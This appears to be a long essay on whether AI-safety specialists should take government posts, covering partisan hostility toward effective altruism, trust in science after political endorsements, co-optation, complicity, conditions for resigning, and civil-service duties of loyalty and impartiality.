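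Policy disagreement can't fully explain the hostility, though, because Altman and Musk took much the same position as Amodei and were attacked much less. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's allies found Amodei an easy target because of his politics as well as his focus on safety, and that they thought Anthropic employed too many Biden-era liberals. So past service in government did add to the hostility, but indirectly, because Anthropic had hired former officials.

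The label was also ready to use. In December 2023, *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult* (Bordelon, 2023) reported on the movement's influence over the White House and Congress. By November 2025, Sacks was describing a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025). Forlini notes that about 70% of the movement's members leaned left in a 2024 survey, which made it a natural target for a Republican administration.

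The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* makes an argument that deserves a better answer than the critics' remarks about shrimp. It argues that effective altruists treat their own moral calculations as authority to override elected government. Its example is Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A company can normally choose its terms of sale, so the example is weak. The argument would be much stronger against an official who quietly slowed down a lawful policy because her own estimate of the risk differed from the president's.

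The movement has critics on the left too. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the movement's reasoning gives billionaires moral cover for seeking money and power, though it accepts that some adherents fund worthy projects. A specialist who moves closer to the Democrats to shed the label might therefore not succeed.

There is little evidence that the campaign damaged AI safety as a policy. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the campaign began. By the end of September Trump had signed the safety accord with AI companies, and in October federal agencies published their guidance on agents that evade control. The administration was willing to adopt some of the ideas while attacking the people it associated with them.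 The attacks still harm those people and any office that needs to hire them.

The administration also judged people other than AI specialists by their loyalties. Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin report in *How Hegseth's Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted in September that 10% of the country's 800 or so generals and admirals had been fired or forced out. Keeping AI safety entirely out of government would not have changed an administration that treated its own generals this way.

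### What an endorsement did to trust in a journal

The best experimental evidence on political entanglement comes from a study of the scientific journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021 and analysed the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump. Half of them, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, while the others read about the journal's new visual design.

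Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered belief that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 of a standard deviation and belief that it was impartial by 0.63, both large effects for one short message. Among Biden supporters, belief that it was well informed rose by only 0.11, and belief that it was impartial barely changed.

In a test closer to behaviour, Zhang also offered participants a choice of sources for articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of Covid. Among Trump supporters who had not seen the endorsement message, 37.1% asked for *Nature*'s article. The figure was 14.2 percentage points (38%) lower among those who had seen it. The experiment took place during the Delta wave, when people had good reason to want the information.

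Trump supporters who had read about the journal's endorsement of Biden trusted the journal less. They also rated American scientists in general as less informed (by 0.13 of a standard deviation) and less impartial (by 0.16). There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

These numbers may not apply to an AI evaluator, because they come from *Nature*'s endorsement of a candidate, and a career official who tests models under a Democratic president hasn't endorsed anyone. Zhang contrasts his result with an earlier experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who advocated climate policies lost little or no credibility. Recommending a policy may therefore be fairly safe, while campaigning for the candidate who supports it may be much riskier.

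The participants were also members of the public who answered minutes after reading the message, and Zhang does not know how long the effect lasted. A committee chair who has worked with an evaluator for three years has better evidence about her than a magazine cover would provide. Zhang acknowledges that the spillover to other scientists may depend on *Nature*'s fame, so a little-known fellow who endorsed a candidate would probably do less harm to the field than someone as prominent as Amodei.

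### Working with both parties

One reply to the objection is to place people with both parties, so that AI safety has allies in office whoever wins. Fellowships such as TechCongress already do this. Working with both parties is easier while neither has a settled position, and in late 2025 the Republican position was only partly settled. Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) called the Republicans "the AI party" because of Trump, but noted that Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon dissented and that Congress had twice rejected attempts to block state AI laws.

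Working convincingly across party lines is hard. In March 2026 a group called Humans First brought together followers of Bannon and veterans of a left-wing climate movement in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally of 6 January 2021. Kremer said in an interview for the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the cross-party version was a great idea in theory, but that left and right worked in completely different ways.

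The conservative version soon got more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, to sign a letter asking the president to vet the most powerful models before release. The group grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, and its early money came from Open Philanthropy, so some Trump allies wondered whether it was a front. The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, had already accused the movement of hiring a few Republican lobbyists as "cover" while its staff and donors remained overwhelmingly Democratic. Kremer replied that she had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz and did not know him.

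Kremer's support for Trump is clearly genuine, but critics still used the group's origins against it. A Republican who came to AI safety through national security and had no grant from the usual donors would be harder to dismiss. A movement whose members mostly lean left will have few such people, so it may do better to help conservatives who already share its concern than to recruit conservatives to represent it.

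Another approach is to build policies around aims that officials already have. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, suggests three policies that overlap with AI safety: developing technologies that protect against AI's dangers, such as faster vaccine development; setting up government offices that can track what new models do; and preparing for an AI-related crisis. Each would also serve a government that cared only about growth or security. Whittlestone insists that the overlap has to be genuine, and warns against "shoehorning" safety into proposals under false pretences.

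A simple check is whether the official would still want the policy after hearing the specialist's main reason for it. A general who wants to know whether a Chinese model contains a backdoor will probably not mind that the evaluator is more worried about loss of control. But he might mind a great deal if the evaluator supported a new testing rule mainly because it would delay an American model the general wanted.

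Shared aims also affect which work gets done. An office that justifies itself on cybersecurity grounds will find money for tests of a model's hacking ability more easily than for tests of whether the model deceives its operators. Arguments about beating China can support faster development as readily as careful testing, so a specialist who relies on them for years may end up strengthening the case for a race.

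### Political donations

The advice to avoid public partisanship is most disputed when applied to donations. Federal campaigns must disclose the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, and a hiring official can search the records in a minute. Gifts to nonprofit advocacy groups usually stay private, but they are much less effective at helping a particular candidate.

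The risk depends heavily on the post. Federal law forbids agencies to consider political affiliation when they hire career staff, but a president may choose appointees for loyalty. In Spenkuch and colleagues' records, the party mix of appointees swung sharply with each president, while that of career officials hardly changed. A donation to a Democrat might therefore end someone's chance of a Trump appointment but make little difference to their application for a career testing job.

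In 2026, an individual may give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election. People who advise against donating point out that this amount seldom changes a result, while the record of it is permanent. Suppose a specialist has a 10% chance of being considered for an appointment by the other party, and the donation would rule her out half the time. Donating then lowers her chance by five percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it does at least a twentieth as much good as she would do in the job. For someone with a 1% chance of being considered, the threshold is one two-hundredth. These numbers are invented, but by this reasoning most technical people can probably donate without much worry, while the few who seriously want an appointment should hesitate.

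Supporters of donating reply that candidates who champion AI safety face well-funded opponents. If everyone who understood the subject withheld donations to protect a possible career, those candidates would get little help from the people who most wanted them to win. Some also compare giving up a donation for this reason to paying a blackmailer, because it rewards a loyalty test. The reply is strongest when applied to the whole group, and it gives an individual awaiting an appointment little reason to be the one who donates.

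Giving to candidates of both parties may not solve the problem, even if many people did it for AI policy alone. Parties generally value loyalty above any one issue, and a reporter who noticed the same names on both parties' donor lists could present them as a coordinated network. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* did something similar in 2026. It used one nonprofit leader's donation to a political committee to connect him with Anthropic. It also noted that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, who introduced AI bills on the same day, had both accepted donations from Anthropic.

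Staying out of party politics does not guarantee safety either. When technology investors launched a $100 million political fund to support the AI industry, the White House said it was "carefully monitoring who is involved", according to NBC News' *White House irked by a new $100M pro-AI super PAC*. The donors included a close Trump adviser's investment firm, but one of the fund's senior officials had once been Chuck Schumer's press secretary.

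### The cost of concealment

Career officials often keep their politics to themselves, and colleagues expect it. Hiding a tie that others would consider relevant is riskier, because people can find it. The Stanford Review's evidence included a 2015 account on an effective altruism forum and a 2016 talk at one of the movement's conferences.

Zhang's experiment hints at how much trust officials might lose if others discover their ties. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had already made one. If ties to a movement work similarly, a senator who hears about them from the official in the first week will lose less trust than one who reads about them in a newspaper two years later.

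Denials have not helped Anthropic much. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", and her brother has said much the same. They may be telling the truth, but the White House memo still cited their family and professional ties.

Avoiding public discussion of parties and presidents can also harm AI safety groups themselves, though less obviously. Newcomers may conclude that politics hardly matters, and researchers have little reason to study it. DOGE's cuts in 2025 surprised many people in these groups. The usual compromise is for most specialists to stay out of partisan argument while a few who don't plan to enter government write openly about what each party is doing.

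Effective altruism's main support organisation has chosen to be more open. Its head, Zachary Robinson, said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret and that it could explain them better, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He sees the attention since the summer as an opportunity. An applicant for a government job may see it differently, since Burns lost the post even though there is no report that he ever hid his work at Anthropic.

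## Staying, speaking out or resigning

An official who disagrees with the people she works for can carry on, object or resign. Critics of working inside government fear that she will carry on and, after a few years, forget that she ever disagreed.

### How insiders go quiet

The classic definition of co-optation comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). An organisation co-opts people when it absorbs them into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region of the South. The TVA needed local support, so it let the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau run its farm programme. In return, these groups defended the TVA. But they mainly served better-off farmers, and the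 TVA ended up siding with them against another federal agency that helped poor farmers.

The people the TVA absorbed therefore changed it a good deal. Selznick distinguished sharing power from sharing only the public responsibility for it. The colleges got power because they had staff in every county and friends in Congress. A lone AI specialist has nothing comparable to bargain with, so her agency is more likely to give her a share of the responsibility without the power.

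James Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, described how this happened to officials who doubted the Vietnam War. He had worked for three senior State Department officials and then for two years on the National Security Council staff, according to the Overseas Press Club of America. His White House superior called him something like "my favorite dove", and he admitted that he enjoyed the acceptance. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate. Before each escalation, his colleagues invited him to argue against it and then went ahead, which let Ball feel that he had fought and the others feel that they had listened. Thomson conceded that things might have got worse faster without Ball.

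Officials who doubted the war were also useful for calming its critics. One of Thomson's senior colleagues spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations for the war, answering critics' letters and meeting delegations of Quakers and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried but failed to get a question mark added to the title.

Thomson called the reasoning that kept such people quiet the "effectiveness trap". An official's influence depends on her colleagues believing she is effective, and objecting too often would damage that belief. So she gives way on one issue to be heard on a later one. By the same reasoning, she should not resign, because outside government she would lose even a small chance of preventing something bad.

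Waiting can be sensible. Suppose an official has a 30% chance of winning any fight she takes on, and a fight uses up her influence whether or not she wins. Today's dispute matters 10 to her, and she sees a 60% chance of one next year that matters 20. Fighting now is worth 0.3 × 10, or 3, while waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 20, or 3.6. But this assumes she will fight next year if the dispute arises. If there is an even chance that she will find a reason to stay quiet then too, and never fight at all, waiting is worth only 1.8. An official who overestimates her future courage may therefore never fight, because each delay looks reasonable to her.

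Thomson's official knows that she disagrees, but a job may also change what people believe. Seymour Lieberman tested this in *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956). In 1951 he surveyed 2,354 workers at a Midwestern manufacturing company. Over the following year or so, 23 became foremen and 35 became union stewards. In late 1952 he surveyed these 58 again, along with workers who had similar backgrounds and attitudes but had not changed roles. Compared with those workers, the new foremen had become more favourable to management and more critical of the union. The new stewards had become more favourable to the union, but had changed less than the foremen.

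The company then cut back, and eight of the foremen returned to the shop floor. When Lieberman ran a third survey in 1954, most of the eight men's old attitudes had returned, while the 12 who were still foremen had kept their new ones. The results for stewards who went back to ordinary work were less clear, partly because their views had changed less to begin with.

Management chose the foremen, so it may have picked people who were already coming round to its view, and matching can't fully rule that out. It is harder to explain in that way why the foremen who were demoted went back to their old views, although there were only eight of them and a demotion could turn anyone against management. The reversal also counts against the most charitable explanation, that the foremen had simply learned how the company worked, because they are unlikely to have forgotten it when they returned to the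 shop floor. An AI specialist who comes to agree with her agency about secrecy may have seen good evidence for it. She could ask herself whether she would still find that evidence convincing after a year back at a university.

### The threat to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) why protest from people like Ball had so little force. Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Voice works better when the organisation believes the person might leave. But if leaving is too easy, people go without complaining, and the ones who care most may go first. Loyalty delays their exit, which gives voice time to work. Drawing on Thomson's essay, Hirschman argued that official dissenters lost power because their colleagues could predict both their objections and their decision to stay.

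Suppose a superior thinks an official will leave with probability p if he overrules her. If losing her would do him harm L and giving way would do him harm C, he should give way only if pL is greater than C. For example, if an alarming paragraph in a report would cause him embarrassment worth 10, and losing the evaluator who wrote it would do him harm worth 40, her objection works only if he puts the chance of her leaving above 25%. Until Ball left in the autumn of 1966, his colleagues had good reason to put the chance of his leaving close to zero.

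A sincere threat to resign isn't enough if the official's superior would be glad to see her go. The technologists who resigned from the US DOGE Service clearly meant it, but their managers were already laying people off, so L was small or negative.

An evaluator in an office as small as CAISI is in a much stronger position. She is hard to replace, and her threat to resign is believable because AI companies would pay her more. But a superior who thinks she plans to join one of those companies may treat her objections as an excuse for leaving.

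Hirschman also noticed that an official who resigns still lives in the country and suffers the effects of its policy, unlike a customer who stops buying a bad product. The worse the policy might become, the stronger her reason to stay and moderate it, so officials may find it hardest to leave the worst governments.

### Someone worse would take the job

The usual argument for staying, or for taking such a post in the first place, is about replacement:

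1. If the specialist refuses the job, somebody else will do it.
2. That person would do more harm in it, or less good.
3. Her taking the job has no other effects bad enough to cancel out the difference.
4. If things would go better with her in the job than without her, she should take it.
5. So she should take it.

The best-known test of this argument comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, a man named George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the whole family. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will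 go to a contemporary with no scruples, who would probably push the research along with more zeal.

Williams thinks George would be right to refuse, even though he accepts all the facts in the argument and George's wife doesn't object to the work. On the utilitarian view, George's opposition to these weapons is one consideration among many, and he should drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome. Williams's argument from integrity is that a person can't treat the convictions his life is built around this way and still hold them. George is specially responsible for his own actions, and making weapons would not be a way of opposing them, even if the other chemist would make them with more zeal.

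The obvious reply is that if George's slower work might save thousands of lives, it seems self-indulgent to refuse the job just to keep his conscience clear. Williams himself did not think integrity should always take priority. In a companion case, a captain's men will shoot 20 prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them himself, which would save the other 19. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but he objected to how easy utilitarians found both cases.

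Most AI specialists are better placed than George because they approve of the work itself. An evaluator wants someone to test dangerous models but worries about what her superiors may do with the results. For her, the integrity objection applies more strongly to particular tasks, such as drafting a reassurance she believes is false, than to the job as a whole.

The replacement argument's factual premises are also much weaker in real cases than in philosophers' examples. Candidates seldom know who would get the job if they declined, and the claim that it would be somebody terrible may come from a recruiter or from the candidates themselves. Sometimes nobody else would take the job. The risk of a vacancy is a good reason to accept if the work is useful. But if the work is harmful, a vacancy would do less harm than a reluctant scientist, and the replacement argument fails because it assumes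 that somebody else would do the work.

The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If every chemist who hates these weapons takes a job to keep out a zealot, the laboratory will be fully staffed with able chemists, and each can truthfully say that refusing alone would have changed little.

### Judging complicity

Complicity means responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others chiefly commit. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin try to work out how much of it a person bears. One of their cases is the camps in Zaire to which more than a million Rwandans fled in 1994. Militias that had carried out the genocide controlled many of the camps and diverted aid to rebuild their forces. Some aid workers left, while others stayed because the refugees would otherwise have died. Lepora and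 Goodin argue that someone can be complicit and still be right to stay, if the good they do outweighs their complicity.

They put the factors together roughly like this:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility for her act, which depends on how freely she acted and on what she knew, or should have known, about the wrong and her part in it. B is how bad the wrong is. C is the size of her contribution, which depends on how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether anyone can undo it. S is how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. A person who was forced to help, or could not have known she was contributing to a wrong, has an R of zero and bears no blame. Someone who shared the purpose bears some blame even if she contributed almost nothing.

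Since June 2026, CAISI has not been allowed to publish most of its research. An evaluator at an agency under such a restriction might find that a model gives real help with making a biological weapon, and her superiors might keep the finding quiet.

Her complicity depends first on how bad their conduct is (B). If they are withholding the method so that criminals can't copy it, and are meanwhile making the company fix the flaw, they may be doing nothing wrong, in which case she has nothing to be complicit in. If they are sparing the company embarrassment while the public goes on using the model, B is high. She may not know which is true, and a wrong she could not have discovered counts for little against her. But she can ask, and if she avoids asking, her responsibility (R) increases.

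Her contribution is smaller than it looks, because she did not impose the secrecy, her tests may be the only reason anyone can fix the flaw, and someone can still publish the results later. She also wants them published, so S is zero. If R is 0.8, B is 0.5 and C is 0.2, her blame is 0.08. Suppose an official read her report and then told the public that the government had tested the model and was satisfied. His C would be much larger, say 0.8, and his S perhaps 0.3. With the same R and B, his blame would be 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.56, seven times hers.

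These scores are invented, and nobody can measure such things precisely, but they help show where the danger lies. The evaluator bears little blame for running tests whose results stay secret, and the good she does by getting flaws fixed easily outweighs it. This changes once officials cite her tests as a reason to trust the model, because her work then makes a false reassurance believable.

### The case for leaving collaborators alone

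Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks outsiders are too hard on people who work with a bad administration. Astral Codex Ten's *Support Your Local Collaborator* draws on his minor involvement in several campaigns, mostly about medicine or AI, to stop damaging proposals from Trump officials. He says protests by Democrats seldom worked and could convince officials that they were on the right track, while objections from people who had supported Trump sometimes worked. But such people are scarce, and each objection reduces their standing. Many who served in Trump's first term eventually denounced him and lost any chance of being heard, and people whose only qualification was loyalty replaced them.

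Alexander asks outsiders not to demand that someone doing useful work at a conservative think tank also condemn the president. If they think that person's silence matters, he says, they should raise it in private. He also thinks they should expect a policy paper written for the administration to treat the administration as a reasonable partner. He wrote one on health policy and was told it had some good effects, though several readers accused him of whitewashing. He also wants movements to keep their conservative members, who can get meetings that others can't.

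Alexander answers two objections. The first is that improving a bad government's policies may help it win re-election. He replies that voters barely notice policy. He says that Trump's approval rating had not moved two weeks into the war with Iran, and that few people would ever have heard of the flu vaccine that the Food and Drug Administration first declined to review. The second objection is that serving such a government is wrong even if it does good. He takes this seriously but thinks each person should decide for themselves, without pressure from others.

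He is more confident than his evidence justifies. He assumes that a campaign made the agency change its position on the vaccine. He also argues that Trump's second term has gone worse than his first because fewer of these people were there to restrain him. But the president's team returned better prepared and put more weight on loyalty, so it might have kept moderates out even if they were willing to serve.

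Thomson's essay gives a better reply to Alexander than either of the objections he considers. Officials build a reputation for loyalty by keeping quiet about nearly everything, and outsiders can't tell an official who is saving her one objection for the right moment from one who will never make it. She may not know which she is. Her colleagues, salary and pride all give her reasons to wait. Criticism from old friends is one of the few pressures to speak, and Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, asks those friends to stop. He also considers only whether good policy wins votes. Capable staff can make a bad policy work better too, as Thomson's colleagues did when they spent their days soothing the war's critics.

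This reply is a stronger argument for asking hard questions than for public denunciation. A friend who asks her in private what she has objected to this year keeps up the pressure without harming her position at work. Alexander allows for such questions, but his advice to "lay off" people who join would discourage them.

### The president's scientists

President Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its members were mostly university scientists who served part-time and gave their advice in confidence.

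Confidential advice achieved a good deal while presidents wanted it. In 1958 the committee urged Eisenhower to create a civilian space agency, which became NASA. It also persuaded him that a ban on nuclear tests deserved serious technical study. This led to talks with the Soviet Union and, in 1963, to a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. That same year President Kennedy published the committee's report on pesticides, which supported much of what Rachel Carson had written in *Silent Spring*.

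In 1969 Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had designed the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test device, chaired a White House panel on the supersonic transport, a passenger jet that Boeing was developing largely with public money. The panel advised the government to stop funding the plane, but President Nixon backed it and his staff kept the report secret. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had also argued against a subsidy, but he supported the plane once Nixon had decided.

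Garwin testified to Congress against the plane in 1970, relying on public information to avoid revealing the panel's report. He told legislators that the plane would make as much noise on take-off as 50 jumbo jets. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end the funding. The administration released the panel's report that August, after a lawsuit.

DuBridge kept his access but lost the argument, though Garwin deserves only part of the credit. Environmental groups had campaigned against sonic booms for years, and Senator William Proxmire had long attacked the cost. But the vote was close, and Garwin was hard to dismiss as a crank.

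In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was abolishing the committee, together with the White House science office. Public dissent probably contributed, though nobody can say how much was due to the supersonic transport. Garwin's testimony is often blamed and did anger the White House, but almost two years had passed since the Senate vote, and there were many other reasons. Former members of the committee had publicly opposed Nixon's missile defence system, many academic scientists opposed the war in Vietnam, and Nixon wanted a smaller White House staff. The committee's influence had also been falling since the mid-1960s.

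Garwin himself suffered little. He finished his term and went on advising governments for decades. The harm fell on his colleagues and on later presidents, who had no science office in the White House until Congress created a new one in 1976. An official who is thinking of speaking out should consider such harm to others, because they have not agreed to bear it.

The episode doesn't fit Alexander's account very well. Legislators listened to Garwin because of what he knew, and he had never built a record of loyalty to Nixon. He also had two advantages that many insiders lack: IBM paid his salary, and Congress could stop the project without the president's consent. A full-time AI evaluator would risk her job, and the rules on official speech and classified information would limit what she could say. Whether Congress could act on what she said would depend on the subject. Congress can end funding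 for an aircraft with one vote, but restricting a private company's model would normally take a law that the president can veto.

George Kistiakowsky had been Eisenhower's second science adviser. In 1968 he gave up his work for the Pentagon over the Vietnam War, but American bombing continued for years.

### Conditions for resigning

American officials rarely resign in public protest. For *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck examined several hundred resignations from senior posts between 1900 and 1970. Fewer than one in ten of the officials said publicly that they had left over policy. Thomson suggested that one reason is that American officials have nothing comparable to the seat in Parliament that a British minister goes back to after resigning.

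Before her first day, an official can write down what would make her leave, which makes her more likely to act if it happens. The conditions here would suit someone who tests AI models.

| She will resign if | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| a superior changes a result, or issues a summary she knows to be false | Nobody changes a number. The worst finding moves to an annex, or the summary never comes out. |
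| officials use her tests to vouch for a model that failed them, and do not correct this within 30 days | They say only that the government "tested" the model, which is true. |
| for a year, her findings reach nobody who can act on them | She counts a polite email from the company as action. |
| for three months, she spends most of her time defending policies she opposes | The crisis is always about to end, or she starts to call the work "engagement". |
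| a superior orders her to break the law | A government lawyer writes an opinion that the order is legal. |

Most of these failures happen because she is judging herself. She could give the list to a friend outside government and agree to discuss it every six months. The friend can't see classified material, so the conditions have to be based on things she may lawfully disclose, such as how she spends her time. She should be free to revise the list, since she may learn that some of the secrecy is justified, but she should do so only when no condition is close to being met, and explain the change to the friend.

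It is less clear whether an official should tell her superiors her conditions for staying. By Hirschman's reasoning, a threat to resign strengthens her objections only if her superiors know about it. But if she states her conditions at the interview, she may not get the job, and a superior who knows exactly what would make her resign can stop just short of it. She might do better to wait until she is hard to replace, and then mention only the condition at risk of being broken. It also helps to have six months' living costs saved, because an official who can't afford to resign is likely to find reasons to stay.

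The argument that an official should stay because her replacement would be worse will be most persuasive on the day one of her conditions for resigning is met, when she can picture the person who would take her job. She could decide in advance to ignore this argument unless she can name that person and say what they would do differently.

A resignation may have little effect if the official leaves quietly. Anthony Lake and Roger Morris resigned from Henry Kissinger's staff in 1970 over the invasion of Cambodia but did not make their reasons public at the time. Morris later said he regretted staying silent.

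## Doing the work for its own worth

An official who writes down what would make her resign also has to know what she came to do. Three machine-learning specialists might apply for the same job in a department that pays disability benefits. Ana wants disabled people to be paid the right amount on time. Beth wants that too, but she chose this job over a better-paid one because a few years of running AI systems in government would make people listen to her on AI policy. Carla has no interest in benefits and wants to slow the government's use of AI, but she will tell the interview panel that she loves public service.

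Ana serves the agency's mission, Beth serves it partly to gain standing, and Carla uses the post as cover. All three might do the same work in their first month. Critics of working inside government mostly fear people like Carla. Career advice about AI policy is mostly addressed to people like Beth.

Some people think specialists should be more like Ana, and they give two separate arguments. The practical argument is that she will end up with more influence than the others. The democratic argument is that officials owe the public their effort whether or not it brings them influence.

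### Whether influence comes to those who don't seek it

The practical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ministers and senior officials act on advice from people they trust.
2. They come to trust people who have been useful to them, mostly on matters unrelated to advanced AI.
3. People who are after trust do less useful work, or others see through them.
4. So a specialist who wants influence over AI will get more of it by concentrating on the job.

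The third premise draws on the political theorist Jon Elster. His *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007) describes "states that are essentially by-products", which nobody can bring about by actions "motivated only by the desire to realize them". Examples include sleep and laughter (people can't tickle themselves), as well as some kinds of success. A scholar who works hard to explain how the brain produces emotion may earn a high reputation, but she is less likely to earn one if reputation is her motive. The chapter *States that are essentially by-products* in his earlier book *Sour Grapes* (1983) makes the stronger claim that the attempt itself prevents the result.

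People can gain influence by seeking it. Lobbyists do so for a living, and the researchers who briefed Brazilian mayors about tax letters set out to change what the mayors did and succeeded. Trust is closer to what Elster had in mind, a state like sleep that is hard to reach by trying, because people decide whom to trust partly by guessing at motives.

Two of Elster's examples suggest when motives matter. The Spartans agreed that Aristodemus had taken the most risk in a battle, but they refused him the prize because he had fought to clear his name after an earlier disgrace. Jean Prouvost, a French press owner who had collaborated with the Germans, wrote the resistance a large cheque once Germany was clearly losing, and after the war a court dropped the case against him. Elster suspects that Prouvost went free because the resistance had needed the money and felt obliged to keep its side of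 the deal.

An agency that can't fill its technical posts resembles the resistance. A minister whose payment system has just crashed won't ask why the engineer who can repair it joined the department. But he may well ask when the same engineer tells him a new AI model is too dangerous to use, because he can't check that claim himself. Beth's motives will therefore matter least when she makes routine repairs and most when she gives the advice she took the job to give.

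The word "only" in Elster's definition also helps Beth, who does care about benefits. His argument works better as advice about how she should spend her time. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) argues that political work can be deeply satisfying, but only for people with a serious purpose beyond the satisfaction. His example is the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in Victorian Britain and gained self-respect from the struggle because they believed they might win. In the same way, Beth will learn how a department gets things done only if she is trying to get something done, so she will probably learn less if she treats the benefits system as a training exercise.

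The main danger for Carla is discovery. If her colleagues have a 10% chance each year of finding out why she is there, the chance that they find out is 41% within five years and 65% within ten. Long service makes an honest official's reputation more valuable, but it also gives colleagues more time to notice when an official is pretending. Carla may also change, and after five years she might care more about late payments than about slowing AI. Elster borrows Pascal's idea that people who keep faking a concern eventually acquire it, and the workers who adopted management's views after becoming foremen give this some support.

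### What officials owe the public

The democratic argument would apply even if cover always worked. Voters can remove a minister but not an official. She is given her salary, access to records and authority for lawful public purposes, and if she uses them for a private purpose, however good, she exercises power that nobody gave her. Hiding the purpose makes this worse, because superiors who don't know Carla's real aims can't judge how much discretion to give her.

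Max Weber gave the classic account of the official's duty in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He thought an official should object to an order she believes is mistaken, but if her superior insists, her honour lies in carrying it out as conscientiously as if she agreed with it. He thought a politician, by contrast, should fight for a policy and take personal responsibility for the results. If officials fought for their own policies too, voters could not tell whom to blame.

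Weber thought that officials obeyed partly because they accepted a ruler's right to give orders, and partly for pay and social honour, so he did not expect them to be selfless. His standard is about conduct, so Beth can meet it just as Ana can. It is also dangerous if it has no limits, as became clear 14 years later, when many German officials went on working conscientiously for the Nazi government.

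Modern rules for officials put the law above a superior's orders. The UK Government's *Civil Service code* requires civil servants to comply with the law and to serve any government equally well. They must not mislead ministers or ignore "inconvenient facts" when advising them. Once ministers have decided on a policy, officials must not frustrate it by "declining to take, or abstaining from, action". An official who thinks an instruction conflicts with the code can go to her manager, to a nominated departmental officer and then to the Civil Service Commission. If that fails and she still can't carry out the instruction, she has to resign.

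The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires a civil service code but lets it exempt special advisers from objectivity and impartiality, which it does. A British specialist who wants to fight for a position on AI can therefore do so honestly from inside government as a special adviser, if a minister wants her, because everyone will know whose side she is on.

The American rules are vaguer about obedience. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, explains in *Merit System Principle 4* that public service is a public trust, which employees honour by following the Constitution, the laws and the ethical principles of government service. Employees should also show "concern for the public interest". If an official reads that phrase as permission to act on her own view of the public interest, a president's appointees could read it the same way,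 and a career service in which everyone did so would have little claim to protection from either party.

### Officials who work for a cause

Olsson and Hysing (2012), in *Theorizing Inside Activism*, use the term "inside activism" to describe officials acting strategically within public administration to change policy in line with a civic commitment. They developed the idea from case studies and a survey in Swedish local government. The activists in Hysing and Olsson (2011), *Who Greens the Northern Light*, were environmentalists who relied on their expertise, networks and professional positions. An AI specialist who belongs to a safety group and works in a testing office could easily fit the description.

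Such officials can seek consensus openly, or they can act tactically and keep their aims to themselves. Olsson and Hysing treat both as sides of the same activity, which they found varied over time and between critical situations. So Beth might argue openly for stricter testing in March and behave like Carla in June, when she is losing. Olsson later wrote a book about the hidden side. Örebro University's *New book uncovers subversive action among public officials* quotes him on how hard it is to study "people saying one thing and doing another".

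Rosemary O'Leary, an American scholar of public administration, uses the term "guerrilla government" for career officials who work against their superiors' wishes. *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves* (O'Leary, 2009) tells the story of Claude Ferguson, who had been with the US Forest Service for about 30 years. In 1972 his supervisor at the Hoosier National Forest in Indiana, Donald Girton, decided to open part of it to off-road motorcycles. Written public comments ran 20 to 1 against the idea, and Ferguson thought the soil was too fragile.

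Ferguson argued against the plan at staff meetings and lost. He then sent comments through an environmental group. When the Izaak Walton League, a conservation group he belonged to, appealed the policy to the Forest Service, he secretly helped write the appeal. The Forest Service built the trails while the appeal was pending, then rejected it.

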